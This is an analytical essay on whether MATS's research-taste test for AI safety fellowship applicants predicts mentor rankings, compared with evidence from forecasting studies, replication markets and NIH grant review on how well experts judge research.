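Fellowships have to choose people before seeing how their projects turn out. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, places about 120 people a round with roughly 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS gave some applicants a test of research taste, then checked whether the high scorers were the people mentors wanted. The results are in *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, one of 31 analyses that MATS (2026) ran on how it selects fellows.

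### What applicants did

Applicants for empirical research took the test late in the process. By then a language model had screened out people who clearly fell short, and MATS had used language models to grade the rest on research skills, technical ability and soft skills. A weighted average of these grades, the composite score, largely determined who could apply to particular mentors. Only some mentors chose to use the taste test, and 393 of the 791 empirical applicants who reached this stage took it.

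Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in what MATS calls the "nanobot scenario". MATS scored their answers in two parts and sorted them into four tiers, with a separate label for people who had misused AI tools. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the next round's version, in which one applicant spent about an hour and a half on a fictional AI scenario, coming up with hypotheses and prioritizing follow-ups. This applicant thought the test was mainly meant to show who could reason well without being overconfident or relying on irrelevant details.

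An invented scenario is a sensible way to test taste, because no published paper contains the answer. Well-read applicants still have some advantage, since they have seen how other researchers explained odd results and which controls they ran. But nobody can run the follow-up experiments on an invented system, so the marks depend on what the graders consider a good answer. TASTE has the same limitation.

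The mentors' own checks can depend more on fluency. The same applicant had a 25-minute interview, aimed mainly at assessing research taste, in which they presented a paper received the day before and discussed their research interests. The presentation went very well, which the applicant put down to a lot of preparation. A fluent applicant could prepare and present just as well without much taste.

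### How well the scores predicted mentors' choices

MATS counted an applicant as a success if at least one team of mentors put them on its ranked list. Teams made these lists before the fellowship began, so this proxy measures whom mentors wanted, not whose research turned out well. It also treats an applicant every team wanted the same as one only a single team wanted. The applicant with the 25-minute interview, for example, got an offer after eight of nine teams had said no.

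Mentors ranked 103 of the 393 people who took the test. MATS measured the test's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant outscored a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The taste test's AUC was 0.634, with a 95% interval from 0.570 to 0.694, so it did better than guessing, but not by much.

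| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Average score | Mentors showed interest | Mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.38 | 76% | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.17 | 62% | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.89 | 55% | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.62 | 42% | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.24 | 42% | 12% |

Mentors were about four times as likely to rank an applicant from the top tier as one from the bottom tier. But a programme that admitted only the top tier would have rejected 77 of the 103 applicants its mentors ranked.

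Mentors may also have seen the scores before choosing. MATS concludes that they "looked past the score" of applicants flagged for misusing AI, which suggests that they knew the scores. If the scores influenced mentors' choices even a little, the test would have had an AUC above 0.5 even if it measured nothing useful. To rule this out, MATS would have to hide the scores until the mentors had finished choosing.

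The composite's AUC among the same 393 people was 0.624, so the two measures performed about equally well in this group. This comparison understates how well the composite predicts, because MATS had already used it to remove most of the weaker applicants. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC for the composite of 0.823 among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.678 among the 791 who reached the mentors. Part of that drop is automatic, since mentors could not rank anyone MATS had already rejected. The rest arises because the remaining applicants had more similar composite scores, which makes them harder to tell apart by score.

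A measure's incremental validity is how much it improves a prediction once other measures are known. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the taste score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. The interval for this gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so it just includes zero. MATS concluded that none of the extra measures it tried improved much on the composite. But the taste score and the composite are both weak measures, so even if they carried entirely separate information, their combined AUC would be only about 0.68, assuming both followed bell curves among ranked and unranked applicants.

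MATS also tried counting how many of five measures, including the composite, the taste test and a coding test, each applicant scored above the median on. According to MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?*, mentors ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none and 67% of the 24 who were above it on all five. But the count's AUC was almost the same as the composite's, at 0.680 compared with 0.678. The count weighted weak and strong measures equally, and applicants who had not taken a test got no credit for it.

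### Why the taste score and the composite hardly correlate

Taste scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the composite. The test may measure something quite different from skills and experience, but the low correlation could have other explanations.

One is random error. Applicants have bad days and graders vary, and errors of this kind make any two measures look less related than they are. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from such error. If we know both reliabilities, we can estimate what the correlation would have been without it:

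Corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

We can estimate the taste test's reliability from its two parts, which had a correlation of 0.64 in MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. A whole test is more reliable than half of it, and the standard adjustment gives (2 × 0.64) ÷ (1 + 0.64), or 0.78. This is probably too high, because both parts used the same scenario and an applicant might do much worse on another. MATS gives no reliability for the composite, so suppose it is 0.6. The corrected correlation is then 0.03 ÷ √(0.78 × 0.6), or 0.04.

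With the same reliabilities, the correction would raise a moderate correlation of 0.30 to 0.44, but it barely changes one near zero. Even if the composite's reliability were only 0.3, the corrected value of the observed correlation would be only 0.06. Sampling error matters more here, because with 393 people the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about −0.07 to 0.13, and correcting the upper end gives 0.19.

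Selecting applicants before the test can also lower the observed correlation. Suppose composite and taste scores correlate at 0.30 among all applicants, but a programme tests only the quarter with the highest composites. Their composites are similar, so they explain less of the variation in taste scores, and the correlation falls to about 0.15. Correcting for this selection, an observed 0.03 would mean roughly 0.06 among all applicants. We get a moderate correlation, about 0.35, only if we start from the upper end of the interval and correct for both unreliability and selection.

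Selection can weaken the correlation between the composite and taste more if applicants with weak composites get in because they are good at something related to taste. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 30 have both a strong composite and good taste, 20 have only a strong composite, 20 have only good taste and 30 have neither. The correlation between the two qualities is 0.2. If the programme rejects 17 of the 30 who have neither, the correlation among the remaining 83 is almost exactly zero. Most of the remaining applicants with weak composites have good taste, because many of those without it were rejected.

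MATS let some people through for reasons other than their composite. About a sixth of the empirical applicants in the lowest fifth by composite still reached the mentors. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes some of the routes, including a high score on the coding test and a separate selection process run by Nanda. Only 14 people came through each of those two routes, too few to hide a strong link, but MATS also added more than a hundred other people with lower composites. We don't know whether those people's taste was unusually good.

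Even a true correlation of zero between the test and the composite would not show that the test measures taste. A test of literature fluency could also have almost no correlation with the composite, which covers research experience, engineering, mathematics and soft skills. Someone can be strong in all of these without having read much about alignment. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, for example, is by an applicant who had done research only in automated planning and mathematics.

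MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers three measures that come closer to fluency. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the number of kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in had an AUC of 0.518, and the length of their involvement had an AUC of 0.573. The third measure, how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking, had an AUC of 0.612, not far below the taste test's. It is related to fluency because fluency includes knowing a field's accepted opinions. A high correlation between this measure and the taste score would suggest that the taste test rewards accepted opinions. This remains possible, because MATS's analysis compares the taste test only with the composite.

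### Applicants flagged for misusing AI

The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.24 on the taste test, almost the same as the top tier's 64.38. So answers written with AI help could earn a top mark. In TASTE, though, leading models did at best a little better than guessing. Models may reason well about one invented scenario but be worse at choosing between real proposals. Or the graders may have rewarded clear, well-organized lists of hypotheses, which a language model can easily write.

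The average could overstate how well AI-assisted answers usually do, because graders may be more likely to suspect AI use in an unusually polished answer than in a poor one. The applicants also contributed to these answers. MATS could find out how much by having a model take the test alone and mixing its answers with the applicants' before grading.

Other people may have used AI without being caught. MATS ran an AI-detection tool on the written parts of the applications, which were separate from the taste test. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the tool flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the 2,104 applicants it covered. MATS cautions that some of these flags are false positives, especially for non-native English speakers who use AI to edit their own writing. Still, 37% is far above the 6% flagged on the taste test, and some of the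 55 people in the top tier may have had help from AI.

Mentors ranked only three of the 24 flagged applicants. At the top tier's rate, they would have ranked eleven. MATS takes this as a sign that its labels worked. That may be right, but if so, the mentors were responding to the label rather than detecting poor taste themselves. They might also have noticed other weaknesses, since someone who leans on AI in one test may do badly in an interview without it. Mentors showed interest in ten flagged applicants and ranked three of them, compared with 26 of the 42 top-tier applicants who interested them. If the mentors knew about the flags throughout, we can't use these figures to tell the two explanations apart.

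The flagged applicants also lower the test's AUC, because most of them had a high score but no ranking. Excluding them would probably raise the AUC to about 0.66.

### Whether selection scores predict later work

MATS had no evidence on whether taste scores predict research performance, because the summer fellowship had only just begun when it ran the analyses in May 2026. Its data from earlier rounds show that a measure can predict admission without predicting how fellows perform. In three rounds, the coding test predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. But MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between coding test scores and mentors' later ratings of the fellows.

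MATS regards this as significant evidence against using the coding test to score applicants. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because only admitted applicants received ratings. Anyone admitted despite a poor coding score was probably strong in some other way, which would hide a link between coding and performance, just as selection can hide a link between taste and the composite. The same problem will affect the taste test when ratings of the 2026 fellows become available.

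Those ratings will also be a poor way to tell taste from fluency. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. None of these is taste. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* also finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the ratings. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's knowledge tends to rate their research execution highly too, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the fellow is good at both.

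Fellows also write research plans during the programme, which probably depend on taste more than a coding test does. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that reviewers' grades for the plans correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive rounds. The grades' correlations with whether a fellow later published anything were between −0.03 and 0.08. The reviewers may have been poor judges of plans, but good plans can also fail, and fellows in the latest of these rounds had had only about six months to publish.

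MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that information from the applications predicted publication better, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. MATS built and tested each prediction on the same 21 to 87 people, so these figures are too optimistic. In the two most recent rounds studied, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's existing publication record. People who have published tend to publish again, whether or not they choose good questions.

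MATS has since changed when applicants take the test. For the round that starts in January 2027, it assesses empirical applicants' research taste at a stage they must pass before applying to particular mentors. If low scorers rarely advance, MATS will learn little about how they would have done, unless it lets some of them through anyway.

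## Experts, students and lay people predicting results in other sciences

MATS tested taste on an invented scenario. Researchers in economics, psychology and cancer biology have instead asked experts and less expert people to predict the outcomes of the same real experiments, and compared their predictions with the results. If the experts do no better, either they have nothing like taste or the task gave them no chance to use it.

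### Guessing the size of an effect and ranking effects

The most thorough comparison is in *Predicting Experimental Results*, by the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017). Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. DellaVigna and Pope divided them among 18 treatments, which differed mainly in one paragraph of instructions. Some workers earned a bonus for every 100 points, some earned money for the Red Cross, and some were only asked to try hard.

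Before anyone had looked at the full results, 208 academics who study economics or psychology saw the average scores for three of the treatments and predicted the averages for the other 15. Students and online workers later predicted the same 15 averages.

| Forecasters | Average error, in points | Rank correlation of one forecaster | Rank correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
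| 147 PhD students in economics | 168 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The error is the absolute gap between the predicted and actual scores, averaged over the 15 treatments. The rank correlation compares a forecaster's ranking of the treatments with their actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Academics had much smaller errors than online workers but were no better at ranking the treatments.

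The two measures give different results because many online workers guessed too low on everything. A quarter of them predicted an overall average at least 200 points below the true one, perhaps because the sliders on the form started towards the left. Someone who guesses exactly 300 points too low for every treatment makes large errors but still ranks the treatments perfectly.

A forecaster can also have a small error with no idea which treatment works best. The three scores that forecasters saw beforehand averaged 1,908 points. Someone who entered 1,908 for all 15 treatments would have had an average error of about 129, well below the typical academic's 169. The academics did know more as a group, since the average of their forecasts had an error of only 93 and beat 96% of them individually. But a single academic's error is a poor measure of insight. The ability to rank treatments, like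 discrimination in probability forecasts, is closer to research taste.

More prominent or specialized academics did not do better on either measure. Full and associate professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors, and academics with more citations were no more accurate than those with fewer. Psychologists did about as well as economists. Academics who had published on a treatment's topic had errors about 7 points larger on that treatment. That difference could be chance, but the data rule out an improvement of more than 9 points.

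In one case, knowing the literature may even have made the academics' forecasts worse. Their largest collective mistake was about a bonus of one cent per 1,000 points. They expected an average score of 1,657, not far above the 1,521 that people scored with no bonus, but the workers scored 1,883. DellaVigna and Pope call this treatment "Pay Enough or Don't Pay", after the idea in behavioural economics that tiny payments can backfire. They note that such shared errors could come from a common misreading of the literature.

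The academics also wrongly expected the 15 most-cited among them to forecast more accurately than average and PhD students to forecast less accurately. These academics study human judgment, so alignment researchers' impressions of who has good taste deserve at least as much suspicion as theirs.

Past accuracy was a better guide to forecasting skill than credentials. One treatment paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could work out a good answer because they had already seen the scores for 1 cent and 10 cents. Each 100-point reduction in error on this question was associated with errors on the other treatments that were about 24 points smaller for students and 10 points smaller for academics. Using answers to this question and details such as stated confidence and time spent, DellaVigna and Pope picked out the most promising fifth of the students, who beat the average academic by about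 15%. When forecasts were averaged in groups of 20, the best fifth of online workers had an error of 81, compared with 101 for academics.

But most of this improvement was in the size of people's errors, and the 4-cent question was a weaker guide to who could rank the treatments. People who did well on it tended not to guess too low across the treatments. A short track record may therefore identify well-calibrated people more easily than people who can tell good experiments from bad ones.

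The online workers' success at ranking is weak evidence about alignment research, because everyone has a lifetime's experience of what makes people try hard, and each treatment took only a moment to understand. Someone who has never heard of a sparse autoencoder can't have a useful opinion about how to train one. The comparison between assistant professors, full professors and PhD students is more relevant, because all of them understood the questions. But most spent about 20 minutes on 15 predictions, while an alignment researcher may think about a single project for weeks.

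### Forecasting which findings replicate

Another way to test scientific judgment is to ask people which published findings will replicate when someone repeats the experiment. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and others ran several such projects, and *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from four of them. The forecasters, mostly academics, first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded in a prediction market where a contract paid out if a finding replicated.

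| Source of the findings | Findings | Market correct | Survey average correct | Always naming the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics journals | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and newer psychology | 24 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The last column shows how often someone would have been right if they had known whether successes or failures would be more common and predicted that outcome every time. The survey did no better than this in two of the four projects. Forecasters were also too optimistic, since the average market price was 63% but only 49% of findings replicated. They were most reliable when they predicted failure. Of the 31 findings that the markets predicted would fail, only three replicated.

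Gordon and colleagues also report how well replication can be predicted from the original study's p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. This could serve as a fluency baseline, since anyone who can find the p-value in a paper can use it. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest only 28%. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would be right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The markets' overall accuracy therefore gives no sign of judgment beyond what was printed in the papers, though they may have been right about different findings from the rule, in which case combining the two would do better.

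Lay people can also predict, to some extent, which findings will replicate. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology, including online workers and first-year psychology students, to predict whether 27 findings from the last two projects in the table would replicate. Those who read only a plain description of each finding were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw a measure of how strong the original evidence was, with a short explanation of it, were right 67% of the time.

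The researchers' markets were right about 80% of the findings in those two projects. But a market combines many people's opinions, while the lay figures are for individual judgments. Since averaging alone can beat nearly every individual, as it did in the key-pressing study, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from expertise.

Hoogeveen and colleagues concluded that counterintuitive findings are the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. A lay person can therefore predict replication fairly well by disbelieving whatever sounds odd. In alignment research, this habit would sometimes lead someone to dismiss a real finding, as it would have with emergent misalignment.

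Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) compared experience levels more fairly in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*. They gave the same 100 claims and the same procedure to 98 experienced people, mostly graduate students and researchers, and 88 undergraduate beginners. Participants estimated the probability that the claims would replicate, discussed their estimates in groups and then revised them. On a quiz about statistics and research methods, the experienced people averaged 11.9 out of 22 and the beginners averaged 6.6.

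Other researchers then completed 29 replications large enough to be informative. After discussion, the experienced participants gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% in 61% of their judgments, and the beginners in 69%. The beginners were more optimistic, and predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time, so their higher figure doesn't show that they were more perceptive. When Marcoci and colleagues scored the actual probabilities, the two groups did almost equally well. Quiz scores did not predict accuracy either.

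The experienced participants did agree more with other informed people than the beginners did. A separate team ran a prediction market on the same 100 claims, and its final prices had a correlation of 0.68 with the experienced participants' estimates, compared with 0.35 for the beginners'. Without the replications, someone who judged the estimates by their agreement with the market, much as TASTE uses agreement with researchers, would have concluded that the experienced participants had far better judgment. The 29 known outcomes don't support that conclusion, although they are too few to rule out a modest advantage.

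The market did not improve on published knowledge here either. The team set the starting prices from the original p-values, and those prices were right for 22 of the 29 claims. After trading, the prices were right for 20.

Forecasting a replication differs from exercising research taste because the forecaster already has a result to examine. Someone choosing a new alignment experiment has no p-value to consult, and forecasters seem to do much worse without one. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey forecasts of 26 replications had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes. But when 39 researchers forecast 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in new settings, both the market and the survey were right only half the time, as Marcoci and colleagues report. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, which describes those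 forecasts, lists the missing p-values, the small sample and an unusual statistical method as reasons the task was harder. These 22 tests are much closer to what alignment researchers do than the replications are, and they are the least encouraging result for the experts.

### Cancer researchers judging mouse experiments

Most people can guess whether a cash bonus will make someone press keys faster, but very few can guess whether a certain peptide will help cancer drugs get into a mouse's tumour. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 graduate students and postdoctoral trainees to predict the results of replications of prominent mouse experiments. For each replication, participants gave the probability that the effect would again be statistically significant in the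 same direction, and the probability that it would be at least as large as in the original experiment.

On average, the researchers gave a 75% probability that a replication would reproduce the original study's statistical significance and a 50% probability that it would reproduce the effect size. None of the five replications with results did either. The researchers' mean Brier scores were 0.55 for significance and 0.26 for effect size, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

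On the three experiments that both groups forecast, the researchers did slightly better than the trainees at predicting significance (0.43 against 0.51, where lower is better) and equally well at predicting size (both scored 0.25). This is one of the few cases in which experts did better than people who also understood the question.

This time, researchers with stronger publication records predicted more accurately. Benjamin and colleagues measured those records by h-index, which is 30 for someone with 30 papers cited at least 30 times each. Researchers with a higher h-index also gave lower probabilities. But researchers did worse on the studies closest to their own work, with a Brier score of 0.61 for predicting significance compared with 0.52 on other studies, though that difference might be due to chance. Researchers who felt more confident also did worse.

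These scores don't show that well-cited cancer researchers can tell sound experiments from unsound ones, because every replication failed and more pessimistic forecasts therefore always scored better. Someone who knew no biology and answered 10% every time would have scored 0.01. If all five replications had succeeded, the same forecasts would have made the researchers with the highest h-indices look like the worst judges. Seeing many promising results fail may well teach researchers useful scepticism, but a funder also needs to know which projects are more likely to fail than others.

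There is also some doubt about what the failures mean. Critics argued that the replicating laboratories followed their plans too rigidly when problems arose, and two of the replications had such serious problems that commentators considered them uninterpretable. A forecaster could have been right about the biology but wrong about whether another laboratory would manage to repeat the work. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part, so the forecasters may not be typical cancer researchers.

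Of all these studies, this one is the most similar to alignment research in how much background knowledge its questions require. If specialists are too hopeful about work close to their own, the leading sparse autoencoder researchers may be the people most likely to overrate the next sparse autoencoder project. They are also the people best able to spot a technical flaw in the proposal, so a funder would be wrong to ignore them.

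### Domain experts and skilled generalists

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad also lets us compare subject experts with people who are simply good at forecasting. Its 169 participants included both superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

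Experts forecasting in their own domain and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. A typical member of the public would have ranked about 97th in a group of a hundred participants. Of all these studies, this one shows most clearly lay people falling well behind.

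But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. As *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains, many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The public may have done badly mainly by expecting too much to happen. Combining the participants' forecasts raised their accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the combined forecasts still did not clearly beat the rule that the trend would continue.

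The experts' strengths varied by field. AI progressed faster than either AI experts or superforecasters expected, but the experts were less surprised. For example, they gave a 25% chance to the result AI systems achieved on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, while superforecasters gave it 7%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 21% and 9%.

In climate technology, the superforecasters, who are generalists, came closer than the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

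In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them look right about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but the results would be the same if experts tend to be optimistic about their own field and AI happened to move fast. Someone who backed an alignment agenda early and saw it flourish could have been right for either reason.

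These questions are only loosely related to research taste, since nobody was choosing what to study. The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel on AI. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave in which panelists forecast how AI would affect AI research and development. Once the outcomes are known, they may show whether experts understand the pace of their own field better than generalists do, but they won't show who can pick a good experiment.

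### When expertise helps

These differences arise partly because some questions take more specialist knowledge to understand than others. Knowledge helps people who would otherwise not understand the question, but among those who already did, more knowledge or seniority made surprisingly little difference. PhD students forecast as well as full professors, and cancer research trainees did nearly as well as established researchers. Comparing alignment researchers with lay people would therefore be uninformative, because the lay people would do worse from not understanding the questions. The comparison has to be with people who have read enough to understand them.

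Experts can also outpredict novices only on questions where skill makes a difference. In the key-pressing study, raising the Red Cross's share from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points increased the average score by 11 points. The standard error of that difference is about 37 points, so which of the two treatments scored higher was nearly a matter of chance. By contrast, workers scored 586 points more when they could earn 80 cents by reaching 2,000 points than when they received 40 cents regardless of their score. Most people would guess the direction of that difference. Skill can show up only on questions between these extremes, where the effect is large enough to appear reliably but not obvious. If a set of questions contains few of these, experts and novices will get similar scores even if the experts are more skilled.

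Most of the experts had also never practised writing down forecasts and checking them, so they lacked the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for intuition. Superforecasters have had that practice, and it seems to have made up for knowing less about each subject. DellaVigna and Pope suspect that more forecasting with feedback would greatly improve academics' accuracy, and Benjamin and colleagues recommend the same for cancer researchers, but neither team tested it. Alignment researchers could get such practice quickly by writing down a prediction before each small experiment.

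## How well reviewers in other sciences pick projects

Research taste also includes choosing what to pursue, which is harder to study than predicting the result of someone else's experiment. The closest parallel in other sciences is grant review, where scientists read about unfinished work and decide which of it deserves funding. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, makes thousands of these decisions a year.

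NIH's main research grant, the R01, averages $1.7 million over three to five years. A committee of active scientists scores the applications. Up to three members read each one closely, and unless they reject it, the whole committee discusses it and votes. NIH turns the average vote into a percentile, where 5 means only 5% of applications scored better. It then funds applications roughly in order until the money runs out.

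### Two analyses of the same grants

In 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha found that R01 grants with better percentile scores from peer reviewers tended to produce more publications, citations and patents, as Clancy explains in *What does peer review know?* They studied 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, a score about 10 percentile points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 19.6% fewer citations.

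Reputation could explain some of this difference, because a famous scientist may get both good scores and many citations. But when Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publication record, career stage, earlier grants and institution, the difference shrank only to 14.8%. So the scores added information beyond an applicant's CV. They were most informative about big successes. A score 10 points worse went with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year.

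Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. In this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Its AUC for identifying grants with above-median citations was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible score, 17% produced nothing that anyone cited. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could just identify the best fifth of applications, and NIH could then choose among them by lottery or according to its own priorities.

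The two sets of numbers are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, each percentile point corresponded to 9.6 citations, so a gap of 10 points corresponded to 96, about a third of the 291 citations that the average grant in the full data received. But the standard deviation across grants was about 600, so a difference of 96 is hard to see in any single comparison. A funder that followed such scores would do better on average, but one with only ten grants could not tell from the results whether its reviewers were any good.

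Clancy suspects the teams disagreed because Fang and colleagues used raw citation counts, which a few huge successes dominate, while Li and Agha in effect compared percentages. That difference can't explain the AUC of 0.54, which depends only on whether each grant beat the median. Clancy also thinks neither team found the scores very informative.

### Range restriction

Both teams had outcomes only for funded projects. As with the applicants MATS had already selected, this can hide a real relationship, and it makes reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose reviewers rank eight proposals and fund the best four. If all eight went ahead, they would produce these numbers of useful results:

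| Reviewers' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Useful results | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose reviewers rank eight proposals and fund the top four, and every funded project would produce more results than any rejected one. Across all eight, the correlation between a better rank and more results would be 0.83. But nobody carries out the rejected projects. Among the four with outcomes, the correlation is exactly zero, so an analyst might conclude that the reviewers couldn't tell good proposals from bad. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

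A standard correction estimates the correlation among all applications from the correlation among the funded ones. The 1% of variation that Fang and colleagues found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Percentiles are about five times as spread out among all applications as in the top fifth, so the correction gives about 0.4, a respectable figure. But it assumes that citations keep falling by 9.6 per percentile point beyond the funded range. At that rate, the average project beyond roughly the 40th percentile would have a negative number of citations. The true correlation is therefore probably below 0.4, but we can't estimate how far below from the funded grants.

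It would be better to fund some projects that reviewers had ranked below the funding cutoff and see what happened. NIH came close to this in 2009, when a stimulus law gave it $1.7 billion for research it would not normally have funded. Clancy reports that Park, Lee and Kim (2015) found that normally funded projects produced 13% more publications than the stimulus projects. They were also more likely to produce one of the most-cited 5% of papers from these grants (7% versus 4%). The reviewers had put the two groups in the right order, but the gap is modest given that the normally funded group included all the applications they liked best.

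Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, examined 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that reviewers filter out unacceptable work more reliably than they rank good work. Range restriction is a fair defence of reviewers' general ability, but it doesn't help a funder who can fund only one proposal in ten. After discarding the weak proposals, that funder still has to choose among good ones, which is roughly the situation Fang and colleagues analysed.

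### Reviewers who work in the applicant's area

A reviewer who works in an applicant's area knows its literature better than other committee members, but may also want the area to get more money. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) used NIH applications to separate these two effects.

Bias and better information affect funding rates differently. Suppose a committee without a specialist funds 30% of the strong applications in an area and 20% of the weak ones. Adding a specialist who was biased in favour of the area, but no better informed, might raise those rates to 40% and 30%. Adding one who was better informed but unbiased would widen the gap, to perhaps 40% and 10%.

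*Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft, counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Since better scientists get more citations, comparing applicants with and without a close reviewer would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific qualifications.

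Li also needed a measure of quality for rejected applications. Scientists often applied with research that was nearly finished and published it even if NIH turned them down. Li therefore matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same subject within about a year of the review, and counted the papers' citations. That was too soon for the grant to have made much difference to the papers.

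In Li's draft, each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality did. But committees with close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The published abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

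This is some evidence that knowing an area improves judgment about it. But much of the research was nearly finished, so close reviewers may have heard about the results at a conference rather than foreseen them. The quality measure is also crude, because fewer than a quarter of the applications had any matching citations.

At a US medical school, closeness had the opposite effect on scores. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, helped run a competition for research proposals on endocrine-related disease. They gave each of 142 researchers, from inside and outside the field, 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

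Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Scores fell by 1.1 points on a 10-point scale from the most distant evaluators to the closest, which is large compared with the standard deviation of 1.7 points that remained after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's problems. Using only the closest evaluators would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places in the ranking.

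The results may differ from NIH's because NIH's reviewers knew whose careers they were helping, while the medical school's evaluators saw only the ideas. The two teams also measured closeness differently. In either case, knowing a literature affects how generous reviewers are as well as how much they can tell about a proposal. If an alignment funder sends one proposal to specialists in sparse autoencoders and another to people who work on something else, the first may get a lower score even if it is equally good. Having the same people score both would reduce this problem, although a reviewer may still be closer to one of them.

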